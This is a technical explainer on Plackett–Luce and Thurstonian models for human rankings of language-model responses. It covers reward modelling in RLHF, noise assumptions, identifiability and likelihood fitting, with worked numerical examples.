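# Plackett–Luce and Thurstonian models for human rankings of several model responses

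## Ranking several responses and turning the order into scores

The Plackett–Luce and Thurstonian models are statistical models for rankings. Both assign a number to each item in a set and use those numbers to calculate the probability of every order in which a judge might rank the items. To fit either model, a statistician looks for the numbers that make the judges' actual rankings most probable. The Thurstonian model is based on a theory of how people compare stimuli, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. The Plackett–Luce model is named after the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, whose Choice Axiom dates from 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett, who wrote about permutations in 1975. When there are only two items, the Plackett–Luce model becomes the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023)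 lists uses of that model ranging from chess and wine tasting to the development of large language models.

### Reward models and the InstructGPT rankings

Learning to predict the next word of a text does not by itself make a language model follow instructions. Developers therefore add a stage of training based on people's judgements of its responses. People cannot judge every response the model produces during training, so developers first train a second network, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

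Most later work refers back to InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The annotators first wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these answers. They then ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters trained on the rankings. Finally, the language model trained against the reward model on about 31,000 prompts, with no human judgement involved in this step.

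For each prompt in the second step an annotator saw between four and nine responses, rated each on a scale from 1 to 7, and then put them all in order. The stated reason for showing so many was speed. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. An annotator who ranks nine texts reads nine texts; 36 separate comparisons would put 72 on the screen. Over 33,000 prompts this comes to somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before allowing for ties. (InstructGPT's reward model in fact trained on the pairs and not on the whole orders.)

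Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to give two responses the same rank when their quality seemed similar, but dropped the tied pairs before fitting. This discards evidence that the two responses are close. A data set in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) shows roughly how large the effect can be. In Vienna, 303 economics students compared universities for a semester abroad. London was preferred to Paris by 186 students, 91 preferred Paris, and 26 had no preference. London wins 67.1% of the comparisons if the ties are dropped and 65.7% if they are split evenly. Assuming normal noise, dropping the ties makes the estimated gap between the two universities about a tenth larger than splitting them does. Close pairs produce the most ties, so their gaps are inflated most. For Barcelona and Milan, where 67 students had no preference, the same calculation inflates the gap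 by more than a quarter.

Researchers have continued to collect full rankings since InstructGPT. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four language models side by side and then rank them. Their main analysis used only the top-ranked model from each ranking, but they report that Plackett–Luce fits to the complete rankings led to substantively the same conclusions.

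Human rankings are noisy, and any method that turns them into scores has to allow for this. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Individuals can also be inconsistent with themselves. Kirk and colleagues asked participants both to rank models and to rate each conversation from 0 to 100, and a participant's top-ranked model was also their top-rated one in only 68.8% of trials.

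### Utilities with a random part

A random utility model accounts for this noise by splitting each judgement into a systematic part and a random part. Response i has a reward rᵢ, which is fixed. When an annotator looks at it, the response receives a utility

Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is a random draw, the noise. The annotator then ranks the responses by utility, highest first. The noise stands for everything about the judgement that the reward leaves out: lapses of attention, a mood, a taste that this annotator has and others lack. For three responses A, B and C, the ranking "A, then B, then C" is the event that U for A exceeds U for B, which in turn exceeds U for C. Its probability depends on the three rewards and on the joint distribution of the three noise terms. The Plackett–Luce and Thurstonian models differ only in that distribution.

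Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write the annotator's ranking as a permutation of the K responses. There are K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1 permutations, so three responses have 6 possible rankings, four have 24 and nine have 362,880. A ranking model assigns each permutation a probability, and these probabilities sum to one. An annotator who only names a favourite picks one of K outcomes, and Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, starts from this difference to ask what rankings can add. The ranking likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the annotator's whole order. The usual way to estimate rewards is to choose those that maximise the product of the ranking likelihoods over all prompts.

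The basic model cannot produce ties, because two continuous random utilities are equal with probability zero. Cattelan describes a standard extension for pairs, in which the judge reports a tie whenever the two utilities lie within some threshold of each other, and the threshold is estimated too. For the Vienna students, the estimated threshold was 0.153, on a scale where London scores 0.43 higher than Paris.

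### What an order cannot reveal

Adding 10 to the utility of every response, or multiplying every utility by 3, leaves the order unchanged. The chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* makes this point about the choice of a single best option, for any distribution of the noise. It also holds for rankings, because an order depends only on which utilities are larger than which. Rankings therefore identify only the differences between rewards, up to a common factor. In statistical terms, the location and scale of the rewards are not identifiable.

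Rankings do not determine the location of the scores. Cattelan notes that two people may express the same preferences even though one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. A reward of zero therefore does not show whether a response is acceptable. Analysts set the location by convention. Cattelan sets the worth of one university, Stockholm, to zero; Zhu and colleagues require the parameters of their reward function to sum to zero; and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the finished reward model so that the annotators' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

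Annotators who rank responses for a reward model compare only responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would not change the probability of any ranking. If a poem gets a reward of 2 and a summary of a news article gets 1, the rankings alone do not show that the poem is better.

The scale of the rewards also needs a convention, usually a fixed noise variance, so that reward differences are measured relative to the noise. If annotators became more careful and their noise shrank by half, the fitted gaps between rewards would double even though the responses had not changed. Yellott concludes more generally that choice experiments cannot recover the true mean and variance of the noise, but at most its type, such as normal or exponential. Rewards from two models are therefore comparable only after they have been put on the same scale.

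### Three responses, two kinds of noise

To compare the two models, suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2.221, 1.111 and 0. Setting C's reward to zero fixes the location, and giving each noise term a variance of π²/6, about 1.645, fixes the scale. This is the variance of the Plackett–Luce model's noise, which follows the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The Thurstonian model's noise is normal and gets the same variance here so that rewards are on the same scale in both models. The standard deviation is 1.283, so A is about 0.87 standard deviations above B and 1.73 above C.

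Gaps of this size are plausible for human data. Suppose two annotators share the same rewards and every pair of responses has the same gap. They would then agree 72.6% of the time, as in InstructGPT, if each picked the better response 83.6% of the time, because 0.836² + 0.164² = 0.726. With Gumbel noise, this requires a gap of about 1.63, which is between the two gaps in the example. The calculation is crude because real pairs have different gaps and annotators differ in taste, but the order of magnitude should be right.

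Now let an annotator see only two of the responses, with a reward gap of d. The annotator prefers the better one unless the difference between the two noise terms outweighs d. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, and so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). For independent normal noise the difference is again normal, with standard deviation 1.814, and the probability is Φ(d/1.814), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The two formulas look unrelated and give almost the same numbers:

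| Reward gap | Logistic | Normal, same variance | Normal, rewards stretched by 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.616 |
| 1.111 (B over C) | 0.752 | 0.730 | 0.743 |
| 2.221 (A over C) | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.904 |
| 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.973 | 0.980 |

With equal variances, the curves differ by at most 0.023. In the last column, the fitted normal model's rewards are stretched by 6.6%, which is allowed because the data don't determine their scale. This brings the largest discrepancy below 0.01.

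For a single pair, both models can match any observed frequency by adjusting the gap between the two scores. They differ only in the frequencies they predict when gaps are added together. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, and B to C, 75.2% of the time each. The logistic model then predicts that they prefer A to C 90.2% of the time, and the normal model predicts 91.4%. Telling these two figures apart would take roughly 2,500 comparisons of A with C, even if the first two frequencies were known exactly.

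*The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) notes that Luce's 1959 book already included a table showing this near-agreement. Hamilton and colleagues also describe the fitted models as usually very similar in practice. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which presents software for such data, cites the nearly identical estimates and easier computation as reasons for using the logistic version. That seems a sound choice for pairs with independent noise.

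With three responses, the same draw of B's noise affects both whether B overtakes A and whether it stays ahead of C, so the distribution of each noise term matters, not just the distribution of the differences. Several noise distributions produce logistic differences, and no experiment on pairs can distinguish them. Yellott's 1977 paper proves that once judges also choose among three items, only the Gumbel distribution reproduces Luce's formula.

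One rival to the Gumbel curve is its mirror image, with the long tail on the left. It gives exactly the same probability for every pair, but different probabilities for orders of three. In a computer search, Yellott (1980) found that the difference never exceeded 0.05, and judged it practically impossible to detect by experiment. Detecting a difference of that size would take a few hundred rankings of the same three responses, whereas reward-model data are spread over tens of thousands of prompts. The shape of independent noise therefore matters more with three or more responses than with two, though perhaps still not very much.

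Correlation between noise terms could matter much more. Kirk and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied the odds of its being a participant's favourite by 1.57. The rewards should include the average preference for length, but some annotators presumably like length more than average, and others prefer brevity. An annotator's departure from the average raises or lowers the value they place on all the long responses in a set together, so the noise terms of those responses are correlated. A Thurstonian model can represent this with a covariance matrix, a table of the variance of each response's noise and the covariance of each pair. The Plackett–Luce model cannot, because it assumes the noise terms are independent.

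The Plackett–Luce model has an explicit formula for the probability of a ranking. This is hardly an advantage for pairs, because the normal model has an explicit expression too. For larger sets, *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) states that explicit choice probabilities exist only for special kinds of noise, such as Gumbel noise, which it calls double-exponential. The Thurstonian probability of a ranking is an integral that usually has no closed form, so a computer has to approximate it for each ranking in the data, but the Thurstonian model can represent correlated noise. For rankings of four to nine responses, the choice between the two models therefore depends on how much computation the integral takes and how far annotators' noise departs from independence.

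## The Plackett–Luce model

Luce's 1959 theory of choice starts from a condition on the probabilities with which people pick one item from a set, without assuming utilities or noise. One more assumption gives a formula for the probability of a whole ranking. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each item's utility gives the same formula, and this derivation makes it easier to see when the formula would fail.

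### From picking one response to ranking them all

Let p(a, S) be the probability that an annotator picks response a as the best of a set S, and let T be a smaller set inside S that also contains a. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020), Luce's choice axiom reads

p(a, S) = p(a, T) × p(T, S),

where p(T, S) is the probability that the annotator's pick from S lies in T. Picking a directly is then as likely as first narrowing the set to T and afterwards picking a from T. In the example with responses A, B and C, the favourite is A or B 92.5% of the time, and annotators prefer A to B 75.2% of the time. Under the axiom they must therefore pick A from all three 69.5% of the time.

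The axiom reduces every choice to one number per response. Let wᵢ be the probability of picking response i from the full set. Rearranging the axiom gives, for any smaller set T,

p(i, T) = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all responses in T).

The division is always defined because Luce also assumed that every response has some chance of beating every other. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so multiplying every weight by the same constant leaves the probabilities unchanged. Setting wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) writes the weights in terms of rewards and turns the formula into the softmax, the function machine-learning researchers commonly use to turn scores into probabilities. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2.221, 1.111 and 0, their weights are 9.22, 3.04 and 1, and annotators pick each as the best of the three with probabilities of 0.695, 0.229 and 0.075, respectively.

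None of this yet concerns rankings. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, list the missing piece as a separate assumption, Luce's Ranking Postulate. An annotator who obeys it picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on, and each pick has the same probabilities as if the annotator had seen only the responses that remain. If the responses are numbered from best to worst in the annotator's order, the probability of the whole ranking is

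w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K) × w₂/(w₂ + … + w_K) × … × w_(K−1)/(w_(K−1) + w_K).

This is the Plackett–Luce formula. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, worked with a larger family of distributions over orders, with up to K! − 1 parameters, and applied it to data that included election votes. Economists and marketing researchers call the model the rank-ordered or exploded logit. For the three responses it gives:

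| Ranking | Probability of first pick | Probability of second pick | Probability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.695 | 0.752 | 0.523 |
| A, C, B | 0.695 | 0.248 | 0.172 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.902 | 0.207 |
| B, C, A | 0.229 | 0.098 | 0.022 |
| C, A, B | 0.075 | 0.752 | 0.057 |
| C, B, A | 0.075 | 0.248 | 0.019 |

Annotators rank the responses in order of reward only slightly more than half the time, even though they rank A first in 70% of cases. The probabilities of the three rankings that place A above B sum to 0.752, which is also the probability that annotators prefer A when they see only A and B.

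### Gumbel noise as a race

An alternative starting point is to give each response a utility, Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ, where the εᵢ are independent standard Gumbel noise terms. The probability that εᵢ is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)), which a change of variable, Tᵢ = exp(−Uᵢ), simplifies. A higher utility gives a smaller T, so ranking responses from highest to lowest utility is the same as ranking them from smallest to largest T. Substituting the Gumbel formula shows that Tᵢ exceeds t with probability exp(−wᵢt), where wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) as before. Tᵢ is therefore an exponential waiting time with rate wᵢ. The ranking is the order in which the responses arrive, as in a race, with A arriving at a rate of 9.22 and C at a rate of 1.

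Response i arrives at time t with density wᵢ exp(−wᵢt), and each competitor j has not yet arrived with probability exp(−wⱼt). Multiplying these terms and integrating over t gives the probability that response i arrives first. This equals wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights, which is Luce's formula for a single choice. Yellott credits this result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) has a longer proof that works with the utilities directly.

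The rest of the ranking follows because exponential waiting times are memoryless. However long one has already waited, the remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start. When the first response arrives, the other K − 1 responses therefore begin a new race with unchanged rates. Repeating the argument gives the Plackett–Luce product, which *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) states as a theorem about the complete order of arrival.

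Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, stress that the Plackett–Luce formula follows from the utilities alone, and that picking responses one by one from the top down is only one way to interpret it. This matters for data like InstructGPT's, where annotators rated every response before ordering them. Finding that annotators do not work from the top down would not by itself refute the model.

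The probabilities can still be wrong. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974) tested both the choice axiom and the Ranking Postulate by asking people to compare occupations in pairs or rank them by prestige, in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige*. Gumbel utilities imply both, so a failure of either would be evidence against the Gumbel derivation as much as against Luce's.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

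The product form requires that the choice at each stage can depend on which responses remain, but not on the order in which the annotator placed the others. *Conditional independence relations and log-linear models for random permutations* (2007) calls a distribution with this property L-decomposable. *Rank-heterogeneous Preference Models for School Choice* (2023) explains that the L stands for "left", because the ranking is built from left to right, starting with the best item.

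Suppose A and B take the top two places in a ranking of four. Stagewise independence then requires that C be equally likely to beat D whether A came before B or after it. This is a strong requirement because the utilities of C and D must both lie below a ceiling, the lower of the top two utilities, and the order of A and B usually gives some information about how high that ceiling is. With normal noise, a low ceiling brings C and D closer together and reduces the better one's advantage. With Gumbel noise, the ceiling has no effect on their order because exponential waiting times are memoryless.

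Stagewise independence places no restriction on rankings of three responses, because the annotator has picked only one response before the last choice, so there is no earlier order for that choice to depend on. With more responses the condition is restrictive, though much less so than the Plackett–Luce model. For nine responses, an arbitrary distribution over orders has 362,879 free parameters, a stagewise-independent distribution has 1,793 by the count in *Conditional independence relations and log-linear models for random permutations*, and the Plackett–Luce model has 8. The condition also depends on whether the ranking is built from the best response down or from the worst up. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) gives a Plackett–Luce distribution over four items that no process of repeatedly eliminating the worst item can reproduce.

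The large drop from 1,793 parameters to 8 comes from the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). For any two responses a and b, and any set S that contains both, IIA requires

p(a, S) / p(b, S) = p(a, {a, b}) / p(b, {a, b}).

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the odds between two responses not depend on what else the annotator sees. In the example, annotators pick A over B at odds of 3.03 to 1 whether or not C is on the screen. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* notes that IIA is equivalent to Luce's axiom when no choice has probability zero.

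IIA requires that the odds between two responses not depend on which others are available, whereas stagewise independence requires that each choice not depend on the order of the responses already placed. An annotator might look for accuracy while four responses remain and for brevity once only two are left. These choices depend only on the remaining set, so stagewise independence holds, but the odds between an accurate response and a short one change with the size of the set, which violates IIA. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) studies models of this general kind, which build a ranking by repeated selection but allow more flexible choice rules than the softmax.

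Luce's Ranking Postulate closes the gap between the two conditions. It requires not just that the order of earlier picks be irrelevant, but that the choice between the last two responses have the same probabilities as a fresh comparison of that pair. Combined with utilities, this is enough to force Luce's axiom, as Yellott shows in the 1980 paper. A finishes above B either if A comes first of the three, or if C comes first and A then beats B. So

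P(A above B) = P(A first) + P(C first) × P(A above B),

and solving for P(A above B) gives P(A first) / (P(A first) + P(B first)), which is Luce's formula.

Allison and Christakis write that IIA corresponds most directly to independent noise, though they add that it depends in part on the Gumbel shape. This qualification deserves more weight than they give it, since neither IIA nor independent noise implies the other. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that independent normal noise violates Luce's axiom. Conversely, IIA can hold when the noise is correlated. If an annotator's mood adds the same random amount to the Gumbel utility of every response in the set, the noise terms become correlated, but every order is unchanged and IIA still holds. Yellott's 1977 paper uses this construction to show that correlated noise can leave all choice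 probabilities unchanged. Correlations threaten IIA when they are stronger between some responses than others, as with two near-duplicates.

A direct test of IIA requires choices from overlapping sets, but the same pair need not appear in each. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* gives an example. Under Luce's formula, if annotators prefer A to D more often than they prefer B to D, they must also choose A more often than B as their favourite among A, B and C. The opposite result would rule out the formula, because no weights could produce it.

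Allison and Christakis defend IIA as a reasonable approximation because models that relax it are usually hard to compute or have parameters that are hard to identify. This is an argument from convenience, and it is weaker when the violations in the data are larger. Allison and Christakis also point out that violations are easier to detect in rankings than in single choices, because each respondent reveals more preferences.

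### Why the noise has to be Gumbel

Yellott proved in 1977 that a model in which each item's utility is a fixed number plus independent, identically distributed noise is equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with any location and scale. The theorem requires the difference between two noise draws to have a continuous and strictly increasing distribution function, so that a larger gap between two items always makes choosing the better one more likely, but never certain. It also requires observed choices from every pair of items and from at least one set of three. Rankings of three responses meet this second condition, because under a random utility model they determine how often each response beats the others in every subset.

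Each condition is needed. With choices from pairs alone, other distributions fit equally well. Without independence, the shared mood could have any distribution. Without the additive form, the negative of a response's arrival time in the race can serve as its utility, which produces the same rankings without any Gumbel variable.

The proof uses the extra information in choices among three items. Choice probabilities for pairs determine the distribution of the difference between two noise terms. In Fourier analysis, which represents a distribution as a combination of waves, this fixes the size of each wave but not its phase, so noise distributions of quite different shapes can give the same pairwise probabilities. Choice probabilities for triples determine the joint distribution of two differences that share a noise term. If no wave has size zero, as is true of the Gumbel distribution, this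 also fixes the phases, apart from a shift of the whole distribution.

Yellott also gives a more intuitive reason to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If each drink is replaced with ten identical copies and the person again chooses one, it seems natural that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. This requirement is weaker than Luce's axiom, but among models with independent, identically distributed additive noise, only the Gumbel version satisfies it for every number of copies.

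The best of ten copies of a drink is the one with the highest noise term. For Gumbel noise, the highest of ten terms also has a Gumbel distribution with the same spread, shifted up by log 10. This shift is the same for every drink, so it cancels and the choice probabilities don't change. For normal noise, the spread of the maximum shrinks as the number of copies grows, so the better drink wins more often. If annotators chose between ten copies of B and ten of C, with the same rewards as before and independent normal noise, the probability of picking a B would rise from 0.73 to about 0.85. With Gumbel noise, it would stay at 0.752.

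The argument assumes that each copy of a drink gets its own independent draw of noise, but a person who happens not to want coffee today will presumably not want any of the ten cups. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that Gumbel noise describes annotators well. It does show that the Plackett–Luce model is the only one that satisfies IIA and has independent, identically distributed additive noise.

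### Fitting the model

For one ranking, with the responses again numbered from best to worst, the log-likelihood is

log P = Σ [rₖ − log(exp(rₖ) + exp(rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))], summed over k = 1, …, K − 1.

Software fits the model by moving the rewards in the direction of the gradient. The gradient for a response is the number of stages it won minus the number it was expected to win. Every response wins one stage except the last-placed, which wins none. The expected number is the sum of the response's softmax probabilities over all the stages at which it was still available. If an annotator returns the order A, B, C, the gradients at the current rewards are 0.305 for A, 0.019 for B and −0.323 for C, which spread the rewards slightly further apart. Unexpected rankings produce larger gradients. The order C, B, A, for example, gives −1.448 for A, 0.523 for B and 0.925 for C. The gradients always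 sum to zero, up to rounding, because adding a constant to all the rewards doesn't change the ranking probabilities.

This sum gives every stage equal weight, including the choice between the last two responses. If annotators order the bottom of the list carelessly, including the later stages can shrink the estimated coefficients towards zero, an effect called attenuation.

The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards because each term is a reward, which is linear, minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. If the rewards are a linear function of measured features, such as length or number of factual errors, the log-likelihood is also concave in the coefficients. Allison and Christakis point out that any maximum an algorithm finds is therefore the global one.

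A finite maximum may not exist, however. If the data consist of the single ranking A, B, C, moving the three rewards further apart always makes that ranking more probable, so the estimates grow without limit. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) gives the general condition for a finite maximum. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Responses ranked only once, by one annotator, never meet this condition. Turner and colleagues' software avoids the problem by adding artificial comparisons with a hypothetical extra item. Reward modelling relies mainly on shared parameters. One network scores the responses to all prompts, so the reward for each response cannot be set independently.

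That network also removes the concavity. For example, let the reward be a × b × x, where x is a feature of the response and a and b are weights in successive layers. The settings a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 produce identical rewards. Suppose these are the rewards in the running example, which give the order A, B, C a probability of 0.523. Halfway between the two settings, at a = b = 0, all rewards are equal and the probability falls to 1/6. A concave function cannot be lower at the midpoint than at both ends. Gradient-based training still works in practice, but the model loses the guarantee of a global maximum, which was one of its traditional attractions. Any other ranking model also loses this guarantee when a neural network supplies the rewards.

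Incomplete rankings cause little difficulty. If an annotator orders only the top three of nine responses, the product stops after three factors. For ties, Allison and Christakis add up the probabilities of all the strict orders that the annotator might have had in mind. A ranking with A first and B and C tied gets 0.523 + 0.172 = 0.695, which is the probability that A is best. If all the responses are tied, the ranking gets a probability of one and has no influence on the fit. Turner and colleagues use an extension of the model in which a tie is an outcome with its own probability.

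Allison and Christakis also noticed that the likelihood is identical to the partial likelihood of the Cox proportional hazards model, which medical statisticians already used for survival times. Researchers could therefore fit the model to rankings with existing survival analysis software. The race helps explain the match, since deaths in a group of patients, like arrivals, come in an order that depends on each individual's rate.

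The Plackett–Luce likelihood takes little computation. You can get every denominator in a single pass by starting with the last-placed response's weight and adding the others one at a time, moving up the ranking. For nine responses, this takes nine exponentials, eight additions and eight logarithms, without summing over all the possible orders. Running a reward network with billions of parameters on the nine responses accounts for practically all the computation.

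In models with one parameter per item, fitting time depends more on the quality of the software than on the arithmetic. Turner and colleagues timed seven R packages on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The fastest fitted the model in 0.14 seconds, the slowest to finish took 84 seconds, and one failed to complete the task.

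## The Thurstonian model

Thurstone's theory of 1927 dealt with pairs. An observer compares two weights, two shades of grey or two samples of handwriting, and each specimen makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave these impressions a normal distribution and worked back from the frequency of preferences to the distance between the specimens:

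r_A − r_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

Here σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the noise in the two impressions, ρ is the correlation between them, and x is the value at which the standard normal cumulative distribution Φ(x) equals the proportion of comparisons that A wins. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. If A wins 73% of the time, x is 0.612. When the noise is independent with equal variances, the square root is 1.414 times the standard deviation of one impression's noise, which puts A 0.87 of those standard deviations above B. If the variances are still equal but the correlation is 0.5, the square root is 1 standard deviation, and the same 73% implies a gap of 0.61.

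Thurstone gave two reasons to expect correlation. An observer in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, which makes ρ positive, but an unusually fine specimen can make its neighbour look worse, which makes ρ negative. Thurstone expected this contrast to be strong for weights and greys but slight for complex material such as handwriting and children's drawings, and thought it safe to set ρ to zero for such material. Language-model responses resemble the drawings more than the weights, so his argument about contrast probably applies to them too, although it does not cover correlation from features that two responses share.

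Thurstone treated the normal distribution as a definition when a single observer makes all the judgments, because a psychological scale has no natural units and its spacing can be chosen to make the observer's impressions normal. Normality becomes an assumption when the judgments come from a group of people who each judge once. Thurstone considered it safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of the specimen. Annotators who disagree about whether long answers are good may be such a group.

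The 1927 paper sets out five cases of the law, mostly in order of increasing simplicity. Case III sets the correlation to zero. Case V also makes the variances equal, which reduces the formula to a gap of 1.414x standard deviations. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling and expected a version that allows slightly unequal variances to be the most useful. Fifty years later, Yellott described Case V as the most widely applied of the five.

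### From pairs to whole orders

Thurstone noted in *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931) that asking people to put things in order is one of the simplest experimental procedures. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, describes how the statistician Henry Daniels took up the idea in 1950, studying rankings produced by independent utilities whose distributions differ only in location. Later models also allow the utilities to be correlated. Böckenholt (2007), in *Thurstonian-Based Analyses*, writes that better computation has allowed such models to be extended to many kinds of data, but warns that behavioural studies keep finding choices that contradict their assumptions. Labo (2024), in *The Rank of the Odd Normal Out*, remarks that normal utilities are a common model for rankings, although little is known about the distribution of the ranks they produce.

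The Thurstonian model for rankings gives the K utilities a joint normal distribution,

U ~ N(r, Σ),

where r is the list of rewards and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. (Usage varies. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* attaches Thurstone's name to independent noise of any shape, which makes Luce's model a special case.)

To find the probability of an order, number the responses from best to worst as the annotator placed them and take the successive differences Dₖ = Uₖ − Uₖ₊₁. The annotator returns this order exactly when all K − 1 differences are positive, so

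P(order) = P(D₁ > 0, D₂ > 0, …, D_(K−1) > 0).

Only adjacent pairs need checking, because if the first response beats the second and the second beats the third, the first also beats the third. Differences between jointly normal variables are jointly normal, so their means and covariances determine the probability. The mean of Dₖ is rₖ − rₖ₊₁. If σᵢⱼ is the entry of Σ in row i and column j, the variance of D₁ is σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂, and its covariance with D₂ is σ₁₂ − σ₁₃ − σ₂₂ + σ₂₃.

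The region where every coordinate is positive is an orthant, the generalization of a quadrant to higher dimensions. The likelihood of a ranking of K responses is therefore an orthant probability in K − 1 dimensions, which usually requires numerical approximation.

If the noise is independent with equal variance σ², each difference has variance 2σ² and neighbouring differences have covariance −σ², so their correlation is −1/2. Neighbouring differences are negatively correlated because they share one utility, with opposite signs. A high noise draw for the second response makes it less likely to lose to the first and more likely to beat the third. Differences that are not neighbours share no utility and are uncorrelated. If three responses have equal rewards, a correlation of −1/2 gives each order a probability of 1/6, as symmetry requires.

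### How much the covariance matrix can vary

A covariance matrix for nine responses has 45 distinct entries, but rankings depend on only 35 free covariance parameters. For K responses, the covariance matrix of the K − 1 successive utility differences has K(K−1)/2 distinct entries, and fixing the arbitrary scale of the utilities removes one, leaving K(K−1)/2 − 1. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt give this count in *Structural Equation Modeling of Paired-Comparison and Ranking Data*. The rewards add K − 1 parameters in every version of the model.

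| Noise | Free covariance parameters | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equal variances (Case V) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent, unequal variances (Case III) | K − 1 | 3 | 8 |
| One common factor plus independent noise, unequal variances | 2(K − 1) | too many (6) | 16 |
| Unrestricted | K(K−1)/2 − 1 | 5 | 35 |

Case V has as many parameters as the Plackett–Luce model. Even the unrestricted Thurstonian model has only 43 parameters for nine responses, far fewer than the 1,793 that stagewise independence allows. For three responses, the unrestricted model has four parameters and the data have five free frequencies, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing its fit.

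Unequal variances are appropriate when some responses provoke more disagreement than others. An experimental poem, for example, might have a much larger variance than a plain one. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compares Case III with Case V and proposes a criterion for choosing between them on a given data set.

A factor structure gives the correlations a source. In the simplest version,

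Uᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢf + eᵢ,

where f varies between annotators, the loading λᵢ describes how strongly response i responds to it, and eᵢ is independent noise. If f is an annotator's taste for length compared with the average, long responses have large loadings. The covariance between responses i and j is λᵢλⱼ.

Suppose A and B in the running example are long and C is short, and the taste for length adds as much variance to A and B as the independent noise does. When an annotator compares A with B, the taste affects both equally and cancels, so A still wins 73% of the time. When the annotator compares B with C, it affects only B, so B's win rate falls from 73% to 69% even though no reward has changed.

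Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt applied these versions to two groups of Spanish students. In one study, 294 undergraduates compared seven compact cars in pairs. Models with independent utilities did not fit the data. A model with two common factors fitted about as well as one with an unrestricted covariance matrix and used eight fewer parameters.

In the other, 57 psychology students ranked four possible career areas. Case V fitted adequately, and allowing unequal variances or correlations did not significantly improve the fit. The estimates put clinical psychology two standard deviations above academic psychology, so about 92% of students would prefer clinical to academic. The adequate fit of Case V is only weak evidence for independence, partly because some correlated covariance matrices imply exactly the same ranking probabilities, and partly because the sample was very small. The test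 of overall fit rejected Case III (p = 0.02) but did not reject Case V (p = 0.26). Case V is a special case of Case III and cannot truly fit better, so the test was evidently unreliable at this sample size.

All the students in each study judged the same items, but an annotator working on a reward model sees new responses with every prompt. One ranking of nine texts is too little data to estimate 35 separate covariance parameters, so the covariances would have to depend on features that recur across prompts, such as length, just as a reward network shares its weights across prompts.

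### The running example with normal noise

In *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, Yan and Yoo (2014) calculated the ranking probabilities for the running example with independent normal noise. The table compares them with the Plackett–Luce probabilities. The last column uses rewards that are 6.6% larger, the adjustment that earlier aligned the two models' pairwise probabilities.

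| Ranking | Plackett–Luce | Normal, same variance | Normal, rewards stretched by 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.523 | 0.483 | 0.506 |
| A, C, B | 0.172 | 0.203 | 0.199 |
| B, A, C | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.199 |
| B, C, A | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| C, A, B | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| C, B, A | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

The first row shows the effect of the negative correlation. With normal noise of the original variance, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each. If these were independent, annotators would return the order A, B, C with probability 0.533. The actual probability is 0.483, because noise that helps B beat C also helps it beat A.

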